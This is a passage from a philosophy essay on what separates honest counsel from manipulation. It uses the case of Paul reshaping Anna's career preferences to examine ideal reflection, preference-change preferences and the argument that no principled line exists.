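A more ambitious standard is what Anna would want under ideal conditions, which usually include full information, careful reasoning, enough time and freedom from pressure. If Paul got his way by exaggerating how much the prizewinners admired her, a fully informed Anna would not be fooled. If she was too tired after the parties to think clearly, we can ask what she would want after a month's rest.

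Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, object that these conditions already presuppose second-order preferences. Someone who trusts their calm preferences will want their calm self to decide, but others feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments. Anna, for example, might think she knew what mattered to her better on the night her daughter was in hospital than on a quiet Sunday with a list of pros and cons. They also cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, so consistency doesn't automatically favour the calm self.

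We therefore need to know which conditions for reflection Anna would trust before we can say what she would want under ideal ones. If Paul has also persuaded her that feelings about family are mere sentimentality, she will choose conditions that exclude those feelings, and her ideal reflection will tend to support the preference he gave her.

Some conditions are harder to reject than others. Few people want to choose a job because of a false belief about it, although some patients would rather not know how long they have to live. Ideal reflection is therefore still useful against deception, but it is much less useful when Anna has the facts right and the question is how much status should matter to her. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one.

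Franklin and colleagues also discuss preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences change. Anna might welcome friends who argue with her about her career but not friends who flatter her, while another architect might prefer flattery to argument. Judging a change by these preferences can explain why it matters whether someone paid a hypnotist to stop them wanting cigarettes or was hypnotized without asking, even if the resulting desires are the same.

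Someone who wanted to respect Anna's preference-change preferences could ask her about them. The piano teacher can tell a pupil, "I'm going to try to get you to love this," and carry on with the lesson. Paul can hardly say before the first party, "I'm going to flatter you until you care more about prizes than about having dinner with your children." He would also have to mention the whole change, because Anna might agree to each party without agreeing to the change they produce together.

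Asking people how they would like to change works less well when they haven't thought about it. Anna may have no firm view on flattery in general, and the wording of the question might affect her answer. Small children can't give much of an answer, so their parents have to decide for them. Asking can also spoil a good influence. A friend who gradually coaxes a lonely widower into enjoying company again may fail if he announces the plan.

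Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influences interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. But the shoppers who chose between identical stockings didn't know why they preferred one pair either, and no one had tried to use its position to influence them. If not knowing where a preference came from were enough to make it objectionable, many ordinary preferences would be objectionable too.

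Franklin and colleagues recommend preferring processes that aren't manipulative, that have one's best interests in mind and that help with one's goals. This is sensible advice, but it means we can't define manipulation as whatever violates people's preference-change preferences, because a person would need to know what manipulation is before they could follow the advice. And if Paul spent a year teaching Anna that real friends push each other, she might begin to welcome exactly the treatment she used to dislike. So it is safer to ask about her preference-change preferences before the influence begins. This resembles Christman's question of whether a person would have resisted a change if they had paid attention to it, but it asks about the method, and does so before the method has had any effect.

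### Whether there is a line at all

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that no principled line separates counsel from manipulation. Anna's case gives this view some support. Almost everything Paul does is something a good friend might do. Friends introduce people to each other, praise their work and change the subject when they're bored. An adviser also has to decide what to mention first and how to put it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if a doctor says that 90% survive than if the doctor says that 10% die. The doctor has to use one of these wordings, or at least put one first. If the patient has no settled ranking, the choice of wording may even help create one.

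Some influence from wording is unavoidable, but that doesn't entitle an adviser to pick whichever wording gets the result the adviser wants. The Stanford entry gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car and can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, which he could have avoided. Similarly, a doctor who has to mention one figure first needn't choose it to persuade the patient to have an operation.

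Byrnes could accept this and still say there is no line. Jones's intention makes his case easy, but advisers often have mixed intentions. Paul may want a colleague and also think that Anna is wasting her talent. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, also finds no clear boundary. He thinks that how manipulative an influence is depends on how far it has features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency or having effects the target doesn't want, and that no fixed set of these features is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

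A common reply is that a blurred boundary can still separate clear cases. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who notes that nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain, yet geologists study mountains and climbers climb them. This is partly right, but mountains are easier to compare because we can rank them by height. The flatterer who confesses is more open than the friend who arranges secret meetings, but cares less about Anna's reasons. Without a way to weigh openness against care, we can't say which of them is further from honest advice.

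The best reply to Byrnes is to stop looking for a single line and ask which features make an influence objectionable. Anne Barnhill recommends something similar for practical ethics, where she thinks agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what prompted the complaint. We can ask whether Paul would be willing to tell Anna what he is doing, whether he would stop if she objected, whether he cares if she can see the reasons on both sides, and whether she would have agreed beforehand to his changing her in this way. These questions have principled answers even if they don't add up to a definition. If all the answers count against Paul, he can't reasonably claim to be giving counsel.

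These considerations will sometimes conflict, as with the friend who tries to draw the widower out of his loneliness. The friend can't announce the plan, but may care a great deal about the widower's reasons and would stop if he objected. Byrnes is probably right that no rule settles every such case. But an adviser who isn't sure whether they are being manipulative can often find out something useful by telling the person what they are trying to do, and Paul's plan depends on not having that conversation.
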